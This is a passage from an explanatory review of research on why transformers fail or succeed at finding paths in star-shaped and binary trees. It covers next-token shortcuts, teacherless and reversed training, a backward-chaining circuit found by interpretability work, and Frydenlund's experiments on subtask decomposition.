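Bachmann and Nagarajan also trained GPT-2 large to predict only the first node, which removed the shortcut along with the later nodes. The model still did no better than guessing, and Frydenlund got the same result in 2024 with smaller transformers. This supports the view that the first node is hard to learn in any case, and that the shortcut does harm by removing the help that the later nodes could have given. If the shortcut had instead been keeping the model from learning an otherwise learnable first node, removing it should have helped. Neither experiment explains why the first node is so hard to learn by itself, and Frydenlund's later experiments suggest that the shortcut is not the whole cause of the failure.

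Other researchers have reproduced the basic failure. Frydenlund's models failed on individually shuffled edges when trained on two million examples, ten times as many as in the original study. Hu and colleagues also found that standard training gave an accuracy of at most 1/d on three sizes of tree.

The clearest exception is a larger model that learned to solve small stars with plain next-token prediction. Bachmann and Nagarajan had not tested very large models, which they listed as a limitation. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) generated data with the original code and trained two versions of Llama 3.2, a pretrained language model from Meta. The one-billion-parameter version stayed at chance on every tree. The three-billion-parameter version perfectly solved trees with m = 4 and two or five arms, but stayed at chance with twenty arms or with nine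 edges per arm. Thankaraj and colleagues speculate that larger models are better at computing information early that they will need for later tokens. Pretraining could also have taught the model some of what it needed, a possibility that Bachmann and Nagarajan's list of exceptions allows.

### Reversing the answer

If the first node is hard to predict because the model has to write the route starting from the root, reversing the route should help. Bachmann and Nagarajan changed the answer in the training data from 4 8 2 7 to 7 2 8 4 and kept everything else the same, including teacher forcing. The first token is now the target, which appears in the question. Every later token is the parent of the one before it, so the model never has to choose between branches.

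Accuracy rose to at least 96% for all three models on every tree with ten arms or fewer, and GPT-2 large reached 99.9% even with twenty arms. The models still look up one edge at a time from the previous correct node, but in this direction that is the right algorithm.

Bachmann and Nagarajan take the success with reversed answers as a sign that the models can easily learn the right-to-left solution, which makes their failure in the normal order remarkable. But in the reversed task the model takes one backward step per forward pass and writes the result down, while in the normal order it has to take all the steps within a single forward pass before it writes the first node. The success with reversed answers therefore shows that the models can learn the individual step, but leaves open whether they can learn to chain several steps internally.

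### Training without the correct prefix

In the teacherless experiments, the model is trained with the same dummy token at every position in place of the correct earlier nodes, so it must predict the whole route from the edge list and the question. It gets the same dummy tokens at test time. Monea, Joulin and Grave had proposed this set-up in 2023 as a way to generate text faster, and Bachmann and Nagarajan used it to remove the shortcut.

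When dummy tokens replace the answer tokens in the input, the model can't predict 2 by looking up the edge that leaves 8, because it no longer sees 8 as the preceding token. From the question alone, the easiest node to find is the target's parent, then that node's parent, and so on back to the first node. Each answer position, counting back from the target, therefore gives feedback on a chain one step longer, which restores the supervision lost under teacher forcing.

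GPT-2 large learned four of the six trees this way, with accuracies between 97.8% and 99.9%. Three are in the table, and the fourth has two arms of nine edges. On a tree with five arms, Bachmann and Nagarajan found that accuracy on the later nodes improved first during training, as it would if the model were building its solution backward from the target. Noroozizadeh and colleagues have since reproduced this order. A model that builds its solution backward must work out and store the rest of the route before it outputs the first node, which is a strong form of lookahead.

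This is the best evidence for the proposed mechanism. Changing only the input during training, with the same model, trees and number of examples, raised accuracy on the tree with five arms from 19.4% to 99.0%.

The evidence is also limited, because teacherless training worked in five of the 18 combinations of model and tree. GPT-Mini learned only the smallest tree, and Mamba learned none. In most of the failed combinations, the models couldn't fit the training examples. Removing the shortcut also removed the easy part of the task, so these models had nothing easier to learn first. GPT-2 large was both the largest model and the only pretrained one, so the experiment doesn't show whether size or pretraining made the difference. Hu and colleagues saw a similar pattern, in which teacherless training succeeded on the smallest tree but failed on trees with five arms or longer arms.

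### From stars to stories

Bachmann and Nagarajan expected the same failure wherever a writer must decide a later part of a text before an earlier one. Apart from stars, they tested only the addition of three-digit numbers. Addition has a mild form of the problem, because carries move from right to left while the model writes the sum from left to right. GPT-Mini learned from fewer examples with teacherless training than with standard training, and from fewer still when the digits of the sum were reversed. Needing more examples is a much milder failure than staying at chance accuracy. The shortcut is also harder to identify, though it may be that the leading digits of a sum help predict the rest. For example, if two single digits add up to ten or more, the last digit of the sum can't be 9 and is most likely to be 0.

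The main example is a story in which two friends, Alex and Bob, are fighting an evil king when Bob suddenly attacks Alex and loses. As he dies, Bob reveals that he was a double agent. He had to obey the king's order to attack in order to keep the king's trust, but he lost on purpose. He tells Alex the king's secrets, and Alex wins. The writer must know that Bob is a double agent before writing the attack.

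Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model trained on such stories would learn to predict the revelation from the events leading up to it, as it learns to predict 2 from 8. The revelation would then no longer help it learn how to write the attack. The model would produce arbitrary twists and then contrive explanations for them, no matter how many novels it had trained on.

Bachmann and Nagarajan ran no experiment on stories. They call the hypothesis hard to test and say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text. Frydenlund later criticised the conjecture for lacking empirical support. The analogy also has a weak point. Only one first node in a star is correct, and nothing near the root indicates which, whereas a story can open in many acceptable ways and its early sentences usually narrow down what follows.

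*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) returns to the subject, again using artificial tasks. In one task, the model must produce two nodes and then the parent they share, drawing on a graph it has memorised. The paper compares this to writing a pun, where the writer needs the punchline in mind before writing the set-up. Next-token training worked on these tasks but produced fewer original, valid answers than teacherless training. The paper describes this as inefficient use of data, in contrast to the outright failure on star-shaped trees.

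Evidence from real text is indirect, and some of it counts against the strong form of the conjecture. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) cites Anthropic research in which a language model writing rhyming couplets planned ahead, though only over a line or two of verse. The model chose candidate rhyme words before it began the line, and when the researchers replaced the planned word, it wrote the line to fit the new one.

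Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had four language models write 2,000 stories and tested whether the models' internal activations predicted the types of upcoming events, such as a change in a relationship between characters. The activations gave better-than-baseline predictions for at least four events ahead. Beyond the next event, however, they did no better than predictions made from the text written so far. To plan a reveal such as Bob's secret, a model would have to represent the secret several events before the text reveals it. The study didn't vary how the models were trained, so it doesn't show whether teacher forcing causes the short range.

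## What does a transformer compute when it succeeds on a binary tree?

A model trained with teacher forcing can still learn to look ahead. Brinkmann and colleagues trained a transformer on binary trees using ordinary next-token prediction, and it found routes through trees it had never seen. It likely learned to do this because many of its training answers include forks close to the target, which are easier to learn first. The researchers then analyzed the trained network to see how it picks each node.

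The network is tiny, with six layers, vectors of 128 numbers and 1.2 million parameters. Each layer has one attention head, meaning one set of attention weights, while larger models have many per layer. Training took less than a day on one graphics card.

The model's 99.7% accuracy on 15,000 unseen trees may count correct tokens rather than whole routes. The original paper describes a score for whole routes, but Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, repeated the experiment and found that the released code counted correct tokens. If 99.7% is the accuracy per node and errors are independent, the model would get about 98% of six-node routes completely right. Maltoni and Ferrara's own model got 99.9% of whole routes right after about 50 passes over the data, so a transformer can succeed at this task whichever way the original score was counted.

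### One parent per layer

The tree below is one of Brinkmann and colleagues' illustrations. It forks only at the root, node 12, and its leaves are nodes 15 and 3.

```
       10 --- 0 --- 8 --- 1 --- 5 --- 11 --- 7 --- 4 --- 13 --- 15
      /
    12
      \
       14 --- 6 --- 9 --- 2 --- 3
```

Take 3 as the target. With the edges listed from the leaves upward, the input is:

```
13 15 | 4 13 | 7 4 | 11 7 | 5 11 | 1 5 | 2 3 | 8 1 | 9 2 | 0 8 | 6 9 | 10 0 | 14 6 | 12 10 | 12 14 | / 3 12
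```

The model makes its first prediction at the position of the final 12, where it must choose between 10 and 14.

Each position has its own attention weights, so the head in the first layer can copy different information at different positions. At the second label of each edge, it copies in the first label. In the edge 2 3, the position of the 3 then holds both labels, so later layers can look up the edge as a single item. At the last position, the head copies in the target, 3.

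In the second layer, an attention head at the last position attends to the position where 3 is the second label of an edge. That position also holds 2, the parent of 3, and the head copies 2 to the last position. Brinkmann and colleagues call this a deduction head. It works like an induction head, except that it copies what came before the earlier occurrence of a token instead of what came after.

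The remaining layers repeat the step, each starting from the node that the previous layer found.

| Layer | Edge looked up | Node added at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 3, the target |
| 2 | 2 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 6 9 | 6 |
| 5 | 14 6 | 14 |
| 6 | 12 14 | 12, the root |

The model now has the chain from the target to the root, and the correct answer is 14, the last node before the root. Five layers remain after the first, so the climb covers at most five edges, or L − 1 in a model with L layers. After the model writes 14, the next forward pass starts again at the target and climbs one edge fewer.

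The model also needs a way to stop climbing. When the root is only four edges above the target, the head in layer 6 no longer acts as a deduction head. Sheshadri and colleagues suggested in their earlier hackathon report that the feed-forward networks check whether the climb has reached the current node, but did not test this.

Removing layers makes the task much harder. Maltoni and Ferrara trained a two-layer model without feed-forward networks, which has enough layers for only one climbing step, and it reached only 54% after 50 passes over the data. When they trained the same small model to output the route from leaf to root, so that it could write down each parent in turn, it reached 99.7% in two passes.

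### Testing the climb

Evidence for the first layer comes from linear probes. Brinkmann and colleagues trained a probe on 8,000 examples to predict a whole edge from the vector at a single position, then tested it on another 8,000. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases the probe detects, and equals 1 for a perfect probe. At the second label of an edge, F1 rose from 0.11 before the first layer to 1.00 after it. At the first label it reached only 0.19, because a decoder-only model can't pass information from a later token to an earlier one. For a probe that predicts the target from the positions of the route, F1 rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

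The low scores before layer 1 rule out the possibility that the probe worked out the edges itself. The first head's weights also fit the account, since they make each second label attend to the position before it and every position after the target attend to the target's fixed position in the input. This part of the circuit therefore relies on a rigid format. A model reading trees described in ordinary prose would have to find the ends of each edge some other way.

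The researchers could still read the matching rule for layer 2 from the weights, because the copied target matches the same label in the second position of an edge. They could not do this for later layers because the feed-forward networks in between change the vectors. The main evidence for those layers is causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced.

In the worked tree, layer 3 should supply node 9, so its output should be interchangeable with its output on any other tree where node 9 is two edges above the target. The researchers made such swaps for every head. On routes of up to five edges, the altered model kept close to 100% of its performance.

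This is strong evidence about what the heads contribute, but a head that did nothing would also pass, since swapping the output of an idle component does no harm. Activation patching partly addresses this problem. Sheshadri and colleagues gave a similar six-layer model the same tree with two different targets and moved activations from one run into the other. Replacing the vector at the target's position before the first layer strongly affected the choice of branch. Replacing it after the first layer had little effect, as expected if the model had already copied the target elsewhere. Replacing the vector at the current node's position had a very large effect, so the computation that decides the branch runs through that position.

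Brinkmann and colleagues also replaced the last layers with a trained linear map and drew the resulting predictions on the tree, layer by layer. The drawings show the climb on four example trees, but they are more illustrations than tests, because the linear map is itself trained to predict the next node.

### When the target is more than five edges away

Node 15 in the same tree is ten edges below the root. If it is the target, five climbing steps lead through 13, 4, 7 and 11 to 5, only halfway to the root. A model limited to this climb would have to guess whether the route leaves the root through 10 or 14, because it couldn't tell from these nodes.

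On routes longer than five edges, the swaps still did little harm in the first four layers. Swaps in layers 5 and 6 made the model assign high probability to wrong tokens, so its predictions were worse than a uniform guess over all tokens. The heads in those two layers are therefore doing something other than moving one more step up the tree.

The researchers traced part of this to what they call register tokens, positions whose own content the model no longer needs, such as the separators between edges, or the first label of an edge after the model has copied it to the second. The model uses them as working memory. While the last position climbs from the target, each register climbs from another node, in the same layers and with the same heads. Layers 5 and 6 then bring these partial routes to the last position, where they can extend the main route.

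After layer 4, each position has had time for three climbing steps. Suppose that one register started at 7 and another at 1:

| Position | Chain held after layer 4 |
|---|---|
| Last position | 15, 13, 4, 7 |
| First register | 7, 11, 5, 1 |
| Second register | 1, 8, 0, 10 |

The chains overlap at nodes 7 and 1. Joined, they form a path from 15 to 10, which is a child of the root and therefore the answer. The six-layer model covers nine edges by climbing three chains of three edges each in parallel.

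The starting nodes in this example were chosen to suit the target. The real model can't do this, because the registers come before the target in the input and a decoder-only model can't use later tokens. Brinkmann and colleagues checked 1,000 trees and found that each register tends to start from a particular label. The register at position 36, for instance, starts from node 6 most of the time. It starts from another node if 6 has not yet appeared in the list, or if 6 is a leaf and so never comes first in an edge. Labels are meant to be random, so usually starting from 6 amounts to starting at a random place in the tree. With enough registers, some of the stored pieces are likely to be useful.

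*Finding Backward Chaining Circuits in Transformers*, the researchers' summary for an online forum, describes this as using parallel computation, much of it wasted, to make up for a shortage of sequential steps. It adds that large language models might also have a hidden scratchpad, where they form several partial plans in parallel and merge them in the final layers. This is speculation, because the study did not examine any large language models.

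Two experiments support the account of the registers. In the first, a probe recovered the stored partial routes from the registers after layer 4 with an F1 score of 0.928. The researchers had inferred which partial route to expect in each register from the model's attention patterns, so the result confirms that the registers contain the attended nodes, but it doesn't show that the model uses them.

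The second experiment tests whether the model uses what the registers store. The researchers replaced the registers' contents after layer 4 with contents from another tree, and measured how much the gap between the competing nodes' scores changed. They looked only at nodes with more than one child, where the model has to choose. The replacement had no effect when the target was up to four edges away, almost none at five, and a large effect beyond that. The effect becomes large just beyond the reach of the simple climb, which is hard to explain unless the model uses the stored routes for distant targets.

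How the model joins the pieces is still unclear. Maltoni and Ferrara point out that the original analysis does not identify the circuit that merges them, and they did not find it either. They also note that a model with six layers could in theory go much further. If every layer joined stretches of equal length, the distance covered would double each time, from 1 edge to 2, 4, 8 and 16, so four doublings would span any route in a 16-node tree. Saparov and colleagues later proposed a merging algorithm of this kind for transformers trained on more general graphs.

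### A rule for guessing

Layers 5 and 6 also apply a simpler rule, which raises the probability of children that are not leaves. Probes at the last position could not identify the current node's children after layer 4, but their F1 score rose to 0.479 after layer 5 and 0.982 after layer 6. The F1 score for identifying which of those children are leaves rose from zero to 0.497 and then 0.958 over the same layers.

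Brinkmann and colleagues worked out the rule from the effect of the last two heads on the model's output scores. Both heads attend to every edge except those that leave the current node. Each edge they attend to lowers the score of its child and raises the score of its parent, and each node already on the route lowers its own score. If every effect counts as one point, the tally at the root of the worked tree is:

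| Node | Points as a parent | Points as a child | Already on the route | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +1 | 0 (edge left out) | 0 | +1 |
| 14 | +1 | 0 (edge left out) | 0 | +1 |
| 9 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 15 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 12 | 0 (edges left out) | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The tally identifies the two children of the root without any search. Their scores are tied, so for a target as distant as 15 the model still needs the merged routes to choose between them. If 14 had no children, however, it would lose the point it gets for being a parent, and 10 would score higher. 10 would usually be a good guess, since 14 would be a dead end.

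The researchers claim only that the effects roughly cancel for nodes elsewhere in the tree. A node with two children gains two points as a parent and loses one as a child, so it could score as high as a child of the current node. The real effects also vary in size.

This rule works best on long routes. In a 16-node tree, a route of 13 edges uses 14 nodes, which leaves only two for wrong branches. Such a route has few forks, and the wrong branch at a fork is often a single leaf. A model can therefore get many long routes right without locating the target.

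To see how much the registers and the guessing rule explain, Brinkmann and colleagues repeated the swaps but left unchanged whatever the last two heads take from the registers and from the second labels of edges. The model kept most of its performance at all route lengths, which suggests that little else in those two heads matters. This is weaker evidence than the original swaps because it doesn't test what the unchanged contributions contain.

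### One score for two methods

If planning means that a step depends on how it connects to a distant target, the climb and the merged routes count as planning. The leaf rule does not, because it would give nodes 10 and 14 the same scores whether the target was 15 or 3. The same network performs both kinds of computation, and both use the heads in layers 5 and 6.

The contribution of each part of the circuit depends on the distance to the target. Up to five edges, the climb accounts for nearly all of the model's performance. Beyond that, the model relies on merged routes, and on the leaf rule where these fall short. The balance can also shift within one answer. On the way to 15, the target starts ten edges away, so only the last five of the ten predictions are within range of the simple climb. A correct route of ten nodes may therefore depend on every part of the circuit, and we can't tell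 from a score of 99.7% how many answers came from search and how many from a lucky or well-informed guess.

The training data gave models another way to guess. Maltoni and Ferrara found that the program that generated the trees first built the route to the target, then attached the remaining nodes in order of their labels. As a result, every child of a node off the route had a higher label than its parent. A model could therefore infer from a single edge, without any lookahead, that a node with a lower-labeled child must be on the route.

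When Maltoni and Ferrara removed the bias and retrained the model, it still reached 99.9%, and they report that the original findings held. The bias mattered much more on a related task, in which they removed one edge from each tree and asked the model only whether the root still led to the target. The model got 80% to 90% right with the biased trees, but its accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%, little better than chance, after they corrected the generator.

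*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer case of a heuristic behind a near-perfect score. Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to tell which nodes of a random 20-node graph are connected to each other. The models were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but they got almost every graph wrong when it was made of two separate ten-node chains. Ye and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified transformer with L layers, the right algorithm can work for nodes up to 3^L edges apart. For two layers that is nine edges, the longest distance in a ten-node chain, so two layers should in principle have been enough.

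They argue that training examples within the model's range strengthen the algorithm, while examples beyond it strengthen a shortcut, here predicting a connection whenever both nodes have many neighbours. When they kept the training graphs within range, the models learned the algorithm. Brinkmann and colleagues' transformer had to handle many routes beyond the range of its basic climb, and it also learned a shortcut that is most useful on those routes, which it used alongside the search. Nobody has tried limiting the binary trees to routes of five edges to see whether the leaf rule disappears.

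### How far the explanation reaches

Brinkmann and colleagues listed their separate parent and child tokens as a limitation, because these tokens mark the direction of every edge for the model. Maltoni and Ferrara largely resolved this concern by using a single token per node. Accuracy did not drop, because the model can tell parent from child by their order in the pair.

Edge order is a more serious restriction. The model was trained on shuffled lists, but Brinkmann and colleagues limited their analysis to lists that run from the leaves up to the root. The 15 edges of the worked tree can be listed in about 1.3 trillion orders, and at most 3,003 of those put every edge before the one above it. *Finding Backward Chaining Circuits in Transformers* reports that the model does something slightly different when the list runs from the root down. The model then reads each edge after all the edges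 above it, so the second label of every edge can start its own climb, and all 15 of these positions behave like registers. An ordinary shuffled list falls between these two cases, and the researchers have not worked out in detail how the model handles it.

They also mostly studied a single network. They trained several others with the same design and concluded from the attention patterns that these had probably learned something similar to registers, though not in exactly the same way. Attention patterns alone are weak evidence for this. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) examined models that reason by passing vectors from step to step instead of writing text. Earlier researchers had seen signs that such models explore several routes at once, but comparison models without the proposed mechanism showed the same pattern or its reverse. The swaps and patching in the main study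 are less prone to this problem because they change the network and measure the effect.

One part of the circuit, combining the tokens of an edge, seems to be common. *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (2025) found that transformers trained on several graph tasks also do this, mostly in their early layers, and in later layers when the graph has more edges. There is less evidence that deduction heads or registers are common.

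The network was probably easier to understand than most because it had only one head per layer. The researchers suspect that this bottleneck forces a model to learn simpler mechanisms. They also trained models with four heads per layer to find paths in general directed graphs. Those models succeeded but had too many interacting parts for the researchers to interpret by hand.

A reader of the forum post also questioned whether the result carries over to language models. The small transformer can use every layer for climbing trees because that is its only task. In a model with many tasks, layers used for one algorithm are less available for others, and the model must first identify the task. It might fail on the deepest trees first and stay accurate on the rest, or it might become less reliable at every depth. The reader proposed testing this by training one model on a mixture of tasks in similar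 notation.

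## Why is one tree learnable and another not?

In early 2024, two teams trained transformers to find paths in trees using ordinary next-token prediction, and their results seem to conflict. Brinkmann and colleagues reported 99.7% accuracy on 16-node binary trees, which can fork at any level. Bachmann and Nagarajan reported chance accuracy on stars, which are simpler trees with a single fork, even with as few as nine nodes. But the two studies also used different models, label sets and input formats, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters.

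Most of the evidence on this question comes from one researcher, Arvid Frydenlund of the University of Toronto, who changed the star task piece by piece over two papers. The 2024 paper mostly rules out explanations. In the 2025 paper, Frydenlund got decoder-only models to learn the task in several ways and proposed an explanation for why these methods work.

### What the 2024 experiments ruled out

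Frydenlund trained six-layer transformers from scratch on stars with m = 4 and two to five arms, with 11 runs per setting. No decoder-only run with standard training reached 95% accuracy, the threshold for success. As noted earlier, training on the first node alone didn't help either, so the Clever Hans shortcut doesn't directly prevent models from learning the first node. The remaining question is why a model can't learn from the target's label alone.

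The shuffled edge list was one suspected cause of failure. Every run succeeded when Frydenlund kept each arm's edges together and put the question first, though intact arms let the model use a fixed backward jump instead of searching. When the question came last instead, all 11 runs succeeded with two arms, but only four did with three arms, and one each with four and five. This may be because the model can't easily recognise the root until it reaches the question. Before then, it would have to count how often each label occurs, and many of the occurrences may not have appeared yet. When the edges were shuffled individually, moving the question made no difference.

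Overfitting was another suspected cause. With 100 possible labels, the same tree almost never appears twice in the training set, so a model can associate the answer with any accidental combination of labels. To counter this, Frydenlund showed the model the same tree again in the same batch with a different target. The edges stay the same, so only the target label can explain why the answer changes.

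The table shows how many of 11 runs succeeded on individually shuffled edges. An encoder-decoder model has two networks. The first reads the question and edges, and each position can use information from every other position. The second writes the answer from left to right. In the encoder-encoder model, the answer positions can also use information from one another.

| Model | Targets shown per tree | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 | d = 5 |
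|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decoder-only | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encoder-decoder | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encoder-decoder | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Encoder-encoder | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encoder-encoder | 2 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Encoder-only | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encoder-only | 2 | 11 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Encoder-only, more layers | 1 | 11 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Encoder-only, more layers | 2 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 11 |

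The second target helped every type of model except the decoder-only one. With three or more arms, it stopped decoder-only models from overfitting, but they kept guessing, so overfitting can't be the only problem. Extra layers helped only the encoder-only model.

Frydenlund trained the encoder-encoder and encoder-only models by hiding random parts of the answer, and the other two with ordinary teacher forcing, so differences between these pairs could come from the training method as well as the architecture. The training method can't explain all the differences, because the encoder-encoder and encoder-only models were trained the same way but had very different results. Frydenlund suggests that an encoder-only model might write the target into the last answer position and then use it while processing the edges, but did not test this.

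The numbers in the encoder-decoder row are low, but with a third target per tree, five of 11 runs succeeded at d = 3. These models trained with full teacher forcing on ordinary stars, so the shortcut was available throughout, and some learned the first node anyway.

### A decoder-only transformer can represent the solution

A model might fail because no setting of its weights solves the task, or because training doesn't find a setting that does. To tell these apart, Frydenlund wrote solutions in RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. A working RASP program proves that some transformer can carry out the procedure, but not that training will find that transformer.

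The program for decoder-only models carries the label of each first node outward along its arm and stores it at the separators between edges. Because information can only move forward in the list, it needs two rules. Take the familiar ten-node star with the question in front:

```
/ 4 7 = | 1 3 | 4 5 | 2 7 | 10 6 | 4 8 | 9 1 | 5 10 | 8 2 | 4 9 |
```

1. The edge 4 8 starts at the root, so the separator after it stores 8 as the first node of its arm.
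2. The next edge of the arm, 8 2, comes later in the list. It can look back to 4 8 and copy the stored 8, so its own separator now records that first node 8 leads to node 2.
3. The edge after that, 2 7, comes earlier in the list and can't look ahead. The separator after 8 2 therefore looks back to 2 7 and replaces 2 with 7. It now records that first node 8 leads to 7.
4. The question names 7, so the answer is 8.

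Each join takes at least one layer, so the number of layers needed grows in proportion to the length of the arm. For encoders, in which every position can use every other, Frydenlund also gives a program that doubles the distance covered with each round of joining. An arm of 16 edges then needs about four rounds instead of about 15. This program needs spare tokens to hold the intermediate results, and Frydenlund considers it more complex from a human point of view. The 2024 paper proves this logarithmic version only for encoders, and its program for decoder-only models is the slower, linear one. When the arms are intact, a fixed number of layers is enough for any length.

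Decoder-only models therefore fail because training doesn't find a solution. The two rules may be part of the reason, because an encoder doesn't need them. None of the programs needs more layers when the star has more arms, yet nearly every model in the table did worse as the number of arms grew. Frydenlund doesn't explain this, apart from noting that the number of possible puzzles grows with d.

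### A cleaner failure

The 2025 experiments first remove the side problems that the 2024 paper found. The question comes first, the models train on 100 million newly generated examples, and there are only as many labels as nodes. The models are eight-layer decoder-only transformers, and each setting has five runs.

Standard training still failed in every run, with two to five arms and m = 4 or 6. In all runs but one, the model predicted the first node at exactly chance level and the next two nodes perfectly. In the remaining run, which had five arms of six edges, the model failed to learn even the lookup.

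Frydenlund then changed only the order of the edges. In this version the arms are mixed together, but each arm's own edges appear in order from the root outward:

```
4 9 | 4 8 | 9 1 | 4 5 | 8 2 | 5 10 | 2 7 | 1 3 | 10 6
```

A fixed jump doesn't work because the distance from 2 7 back to 4 8 changes with every shuffle. But a decoder-only model needs only the rule for edges that come later. With m = 4, all runs succeeded for two, three and four arms, and 60% succeeded for five. With m = 6, the success rates for two, three, four and five arms were 100%, 60%, 0% and 0%. So part of the difficulty comes from having to join edges in both orders.

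The ordered version also made it possible to tune the models. Researchers choose settings such as the learning rate by checking which ones give better scores, which is impossible when every score is at chance. Frydenlund tuned the models on the ordered version and then returned to the fully shuffled one. Earlier failures may partly reflect poor settings that nobody could detect.

### Five changes that make the star learnable

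All the experiments below use individually shuffled edges. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached 95% accuracy. Each cell has four figures, for two, three, four and five arms.

| Change to training | m = 4 | m = 6 | m = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | not reported |
| Masking stretches of the answer | 100, 100, 100, 60 | 80, 40, 20, 40 | 40, 0, 0, 0 |
| Ranking future nodes | 100, 100, 100, 80 | 100, 100, 80, 60 | 100, 100, 100, 60 |
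| Nearer targets | 100, 100, 80, 40 | 100, 80, 20, 40 | not reported |
| Mixed arm lengths, up to m | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 60, 20, 0, 0 | 40, 20, 0, 0 |
| Split trees | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 60, 100, 20, 60 | 80, 0, 0, 0 |

During training, Frydenlund masked some of the correct answer tokens that teacher forcing supplies. Bachmann and Nagarajan's teacherless training masks all of them, but Frydenlund found that masking some is enough for the model to learn the task. Another variant replaced answer tokens with random nodes, so that the lookup would often give a wrong result. The variants' results differed little, and none was consistently better.

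Training a model to fill in masked tokens doesn't guarantee success. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) tested such models on stars with five arms. Depending on the random starting point, they learned the backward route in some runs and stopped improving in others. A next-token model in the same study stayed at 1/d.

**Ranking future nodes.** Here Frydenlund kept the ordinary training signal and added a second one. At each point in the answer, the model must also score all the remaining nodes of the route, with sooner nodes above later ones. For every pair of route nodes in which j comes before k, the penalty is

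max(0, 1 − (s_j − s_k)),

where s is the score that the model gives a node. Suppose that, before writing its first uncertain node, the model gives node 8 a score of 2.0, node 2 a score of 1.4 and node 7 a score of 0.1. Node 8 leads node 2 by only 0.6, so that pair costs 0.4. The other two pairs are at least 1 apart and cost nothing.

A second set of penalties requires every route node to outscore every node off the route by the same margin. Frydenlund found these penalties crucial in early trials. A model that guesses gives 8, 9 and 5 equal scores, so each of the two wrong candidates adds a full point to the penalty.

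Ranking was the most successful of the five changes. It is also the furthest from standard training, because the model no longer learns only from the next token. Two simpler ways of predicting the whole remaining route, with equal weights or with weights that shrink with distance, did worse on larger stars. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) compares next-token training with training on two tokens at a time and describes a mechanism that works backward from the target.

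In the experiment with nearer targets, the target in a training question can be any node on the route except the root. The answer is still the whole arm, so the questions "4 2" and "4 7" both have the answer 4 8 2 7. At test time the target is always the leaf. Teacher forcing and the shortcut are unchanged.

Hu and colleagues had tried the same thing without success. Frydenlund repeated the experiment at m = 4 under the original conditions, with 100 labels, a fixed training set and the question last, and only three of 20 runs succeeded, compared with 16 of 20 under the new conditions. A researcher who trained one or two models in the original setting would probably have seen only failures.

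**Mixed lengths.** Frydenlund trained each model on stars with arms of different lengths, from one edge up to a maximum. The test also included short stars, which made it easier, but they can't explain the successes. With two arms and a maximum of four edges, a model that solved every length except the longest, and guessed on that one, would score 87.5%, below the 95% required for success.

**Split trees.** The last change replaces the arms with small trees during training, while the test still uses stars. In a split tree, a node on the way to the target may have one extra branch, which is a dead end. The model has to write out all the nodes of the arm, finishing each dead end before it continues toward the target. One such arm could look like this:

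```
    4 --- 8 --- 2 --- 7   (target)
           \
            3
```

The correct answer is 4 8 3 2 7. After 8, the model must write 3 rather than 2, because the target must come last. The tree therefore adds a fork, but an easy one, since finding that 7 lies below 2 takes only one backward step. The shortcut of looking up the next edge fails only after 3, where the model must jump to 2 and the list contains no edge 3 2.

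Ordinary stars made up 10% of the training examples, because routes in the trees are always shorter than those in the test. The result is therefore not purely transfer from trees to stars. But models trained only on stars learn nothing about the first node, so the trees must have made the difference.

### The same problem in easier versions

Frydenlund explains all five results in the same way. Each change gives the model training examples that need fewer backward steps than the m − 1 of the full task. A model can first learn to match a label, then to find a parent, then to find a parent's parent, adding one step at each stage. Frydenlund calls this subtask decomposition.

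| Change | Where the easier versions come from |
|---|---|
| Masking | Later answer nodes, which the model must now find from the target |
| Ranking | Later answer nodes, which the model must score before it writes the first |
| Nearer targets | Questions about nodes closer to the root |
| Mixed lengths | Stars with shorter arms |
| Split trees | Forks closer to the target |

The original task removes all of these easier versions. All stars in a training set have the same size, the target is always a leaf, and the only fork is at the root. Predicting the later nodes of the answer could still have served as easier practice, but teacher forcing gives the model the correct previous node, so it only has to look up the next one. The only prediction that still requires a search always requires the longest one. Frydenlund calls this supervision "adulterated" because the correct nodes given as input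 keep the later predictions from teaching the model to search.

Frydenlund builds on the same observation as Bachmann and Nagarajan but reaches a different diagnosis. They treat the shortcut as the cause of the failure. Frydenlund argues that the shortcut matters only because it removes one source of easier versions of the task, and that another source can take its place.

### How well the explanation holds up

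The best evidence that the shortcut itself is not the obstacle comes from the experiments with nearer targets and mixed lengths. Both use plain next-token prediction and leave the shortcut fully available, yet the models learn the task, so preventing the shortcut is unnecessary.

As a control, Frydenlund also trained models on stars with varying numbers of arms but a fixed arm length of m = 4, and no run succeeded. Extra arms add variety without shortening the backward walk. So variety in the training data is not enough by itself, and variety in the number of steps seems to matter.

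The experiments also count against a rival explanation from the 2024 paper, that the task is hard because the whole answer depends on a single token. If that were the reason, including several nodes of the route in the question should help more than including one, but it generally helped less. Frydenlund doesn't consider the matter settled, because the extra nodes may also have added noise.

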